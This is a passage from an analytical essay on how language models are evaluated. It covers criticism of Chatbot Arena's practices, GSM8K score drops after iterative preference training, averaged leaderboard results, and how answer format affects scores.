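Human votes have their own problems. LMSYS (2024) described its aim as "live, open, and community-driven evaluations". A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Chatbot Arena's practices favoured large companies. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) explains that this mattered because investors were judging billions of dollars of AI spending partly by these scores.

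The paper's first complaint is that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result. It counts 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average, more than a third of SimPO's lead over Gemma. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but only if the company released the same version it had tested.

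Second, companies whose models appear in more battles receive more data on what visitors ask and prefer, which they can use to train for the Arena. The paper's fine-tuning experiment raised scores on Arena-Hard's prompts, which suggests that such training works.

The third complaint is that the operators retired many models without telling their developers. A retired model keeps a rating based on its old opponents and the questions people asked at the time. If the questions become harder or few of its old opponents remain, the rating is a poor guide to how the model would do against newer ones.

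In April 2025, before the paper appeared, the operators accepted part of the criticism of Meta. Willison's *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”* quotes their statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version, and announced policy changes. The statement concerns only Meta's entry, so it doesn't answer the paper's wider complaints about data access and retired models.

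These problems mainly affect rankings among the leading commercial models. They matter less for the comparison between SimPO and Gemma-2-9B-it, since the main advantage described in the paper went to large companies, and so would have gone to Google rather than SimPO's university team. The Llama 4 case is more relevant because it shows that developers can also tune a model to please human voters, so a high Arena rating doesn't prove that a model's answers are more accurate.

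### Mathematics scores

Tests with answer keys avoid this problem because a model gets no credit for pleasing the reader. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems with numerical answers. Its test set has 1,319 problems, so a difference of 4 points between two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each round. The SFR scores come from Dong and colleagues, Storm-7B's from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from Wu and colleagues.

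| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's released model | 41.9 | – | – | 36.8 |
| Repeat of Snorkel's recipe | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| Same recipe with IPO | 41.9 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| SPPO on Mistral | 41.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| SPPO on Llama 3 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| Storm-7B | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | 74.2 | – | – | 80.7 |

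Snorkel's model solves 68 fewer problems than its starting model, Storm-7B 82 fewer, and the repeat of Snorkel's recipe 127 fewer. Where scores exist for each round, they fell only slightly in the first. Storm-7B lost 8 points in rounds two and three, while its LC win rate rose 21 points and its Arena-Hard score did not improve. For the repeat of Snorkel's recipe, most of the drop came in round three, when its LC win rate also fell.

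Iterative training doesn't always reduce mathematics scores. SPPO used the same prompts and the same reward model, PairRM, as the repeat of Snorkel's recipe, but its score hardly changed. The drop in the repeat must therefore depend on the loss or the training settings, and not only on PairRM's judgements. SPPO may have kept its score because it sets a separate target for each answer.

The SFR model improved by 6.5 points, but the extra rounds probably contributed little of that gain. The single-round version, trained on Nectar's pairs, scored 79.8, and the iterative model scored 80.7, a difference of about 12 problems. Dong and colleagues believe the model acquired the ability earlier, in pre-training and fine-tuning, and DPO helped it use that ability. They point out that the preference data is orders of magnitude smaller than the data from those stages. Their starting model, a fresh fine-tune,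 may also have had more room to improve.

### Averages over several tests

Averaging scores across tests hides most of these changes. Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models: GSM8K, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and TruthfulQA. Dong and colleagues replaced HellaSwag and WinoGrande with two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

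| Training | Average of six tests | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's released model | 65.7 → 66.3 | 65.5 → 65.4 |
| Repeat of Snorkel's recipe | 65.7 → 64.5 | 65.5 → 63.9 |
| SPPO on Mistral | 65.7 → 66.4 | 65.5 → 65.7 |
| SPPO on Llama 3 | 68.4 → 70.3 | 71.7 → 72.7 |
| Storm-7B | 69.7 → 68.7 | 73.1 → 70.9 |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | 63.5 → 66.0 | 65.6 → 67.1 |

None of the six-test averages moved by more than 2.5 points. Snorkel's average rose slightly because a 4-point gain on TruthfulQA made up for most of the loss on GSM8K. But UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA's questions, and without that test Snorkel's average doesn't rise.

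Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Storm-7B did worse on GSM8K but describe the changes on tests other than GSM8K and TruthfulQA as minor. That understates the 4.5-point drop on HellaSwag, from 82.8 to 78.3, which is far too large to be chance on a test with about 10,000 questions. Storm-7B also lost 2 points on MMLU and gained almost 3 on ARC.

Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax", meaning a decline in general ability when a model learns to satisfy preferences. Wu and colleagues suggest this may explain the falling averages in later rounds, and think adding high-quality written answers to the training data might help.

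The format of these tests also helps explain why most scores moved so little. In the leaderboard's multiple-choice tests, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer (TruthfulQA is scored slightly differently). DPO may greatly change how a model writes while hardly affecting which of four options it assigns the highest probability. GSM8K is the only one of the leaderboard's six tests that requires the model to write out its reasoning.

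### Lost ability or a different format

A model's GSM8K score can fall even if the model hasn't become worse at mathematics. The leaderboard shows the model several solved problems and then extracts a number from its reply. A model that has learned a chattier style may solve the problem but state the result in a form that the leaderboard's program doesn't recognize.

Other models' scores in *score 240517* suggest how much the format of a model's replies can affect its score. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores 31% on GSM8K, while the larger Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scores 7%. The larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic, so the format of its replies is the more plausible cause.

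Scores also depend on how a team runs the test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 79.6% in Dong and colleagues' results, 75.9% in Wu and colleagues' and 68.7% in the spreadsheet. This 11-point range is larger than any of the losses from training, so only scores from the same team are comparable.

The losses of Snorkel's model and Storm-7B come from comparisons within one team's results, so differences in test setup can't explain them, but a change in answer format could. Reading the replies marked wrong and counting how many contain the right number would settle the question. If most do, the models can still solve the problems but no longer follow the pattern of the solved examples, which is a less serious fault.

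### The higher-scoring model that Dong and colleagues rejected

Dong and colleagues had a variant with an LC win rate of 44.8% and an Arena-Hard score of 35.7, but it did significantly worse on academic tests. They instead chose a model whose answers people had checked on some prompts.

This is the clearest case of a variant that scored higher on two chat tests but did worse elsewhere. Both tests use GPT-4 Turbo as judge, so comparing them didn't reveal the problem. A team that looked only at chat scores would have released the variant and reported a more impressive result.

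Dong and colleagues knew the SFR model's good academic results when they made their choice, so the absence of an alignment tax is partly due to selection. The results show that iterative DPO can improve chat scores without hurting mathematics, but not that the recipe usually does. They don't say how many variants they trained, how many prompts people checked or how clear the preference was.

### What answer keys can't measure

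Tests with known answers are good at detecting when a model has lost an ability. If a model used to solve a problem and now gets it wrong, its score drops, regardless of any preference for lists or long explanations. But because they check only the final answer, these tests can't measure most of what people want from a chat model. A clear three-line solution and a rambling page get the same mark if they end with the same number. There is no answer key for a tactful email or a useful travel plan, so a model could improve greatly at such tasks without scoring any higher.

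In *score 240517*, two of the starting models, openchat-3.5-0106 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, have nearly equal GSM8K scores (68.2% and 68.7%) and are only 2 points apart on MMLU. But their Arena ratings differ by 56 points, so people would choose Llama's answers about 58% of the time. The two tests barely reflect this preference, even though it is larger than the one SimPO's training produced.
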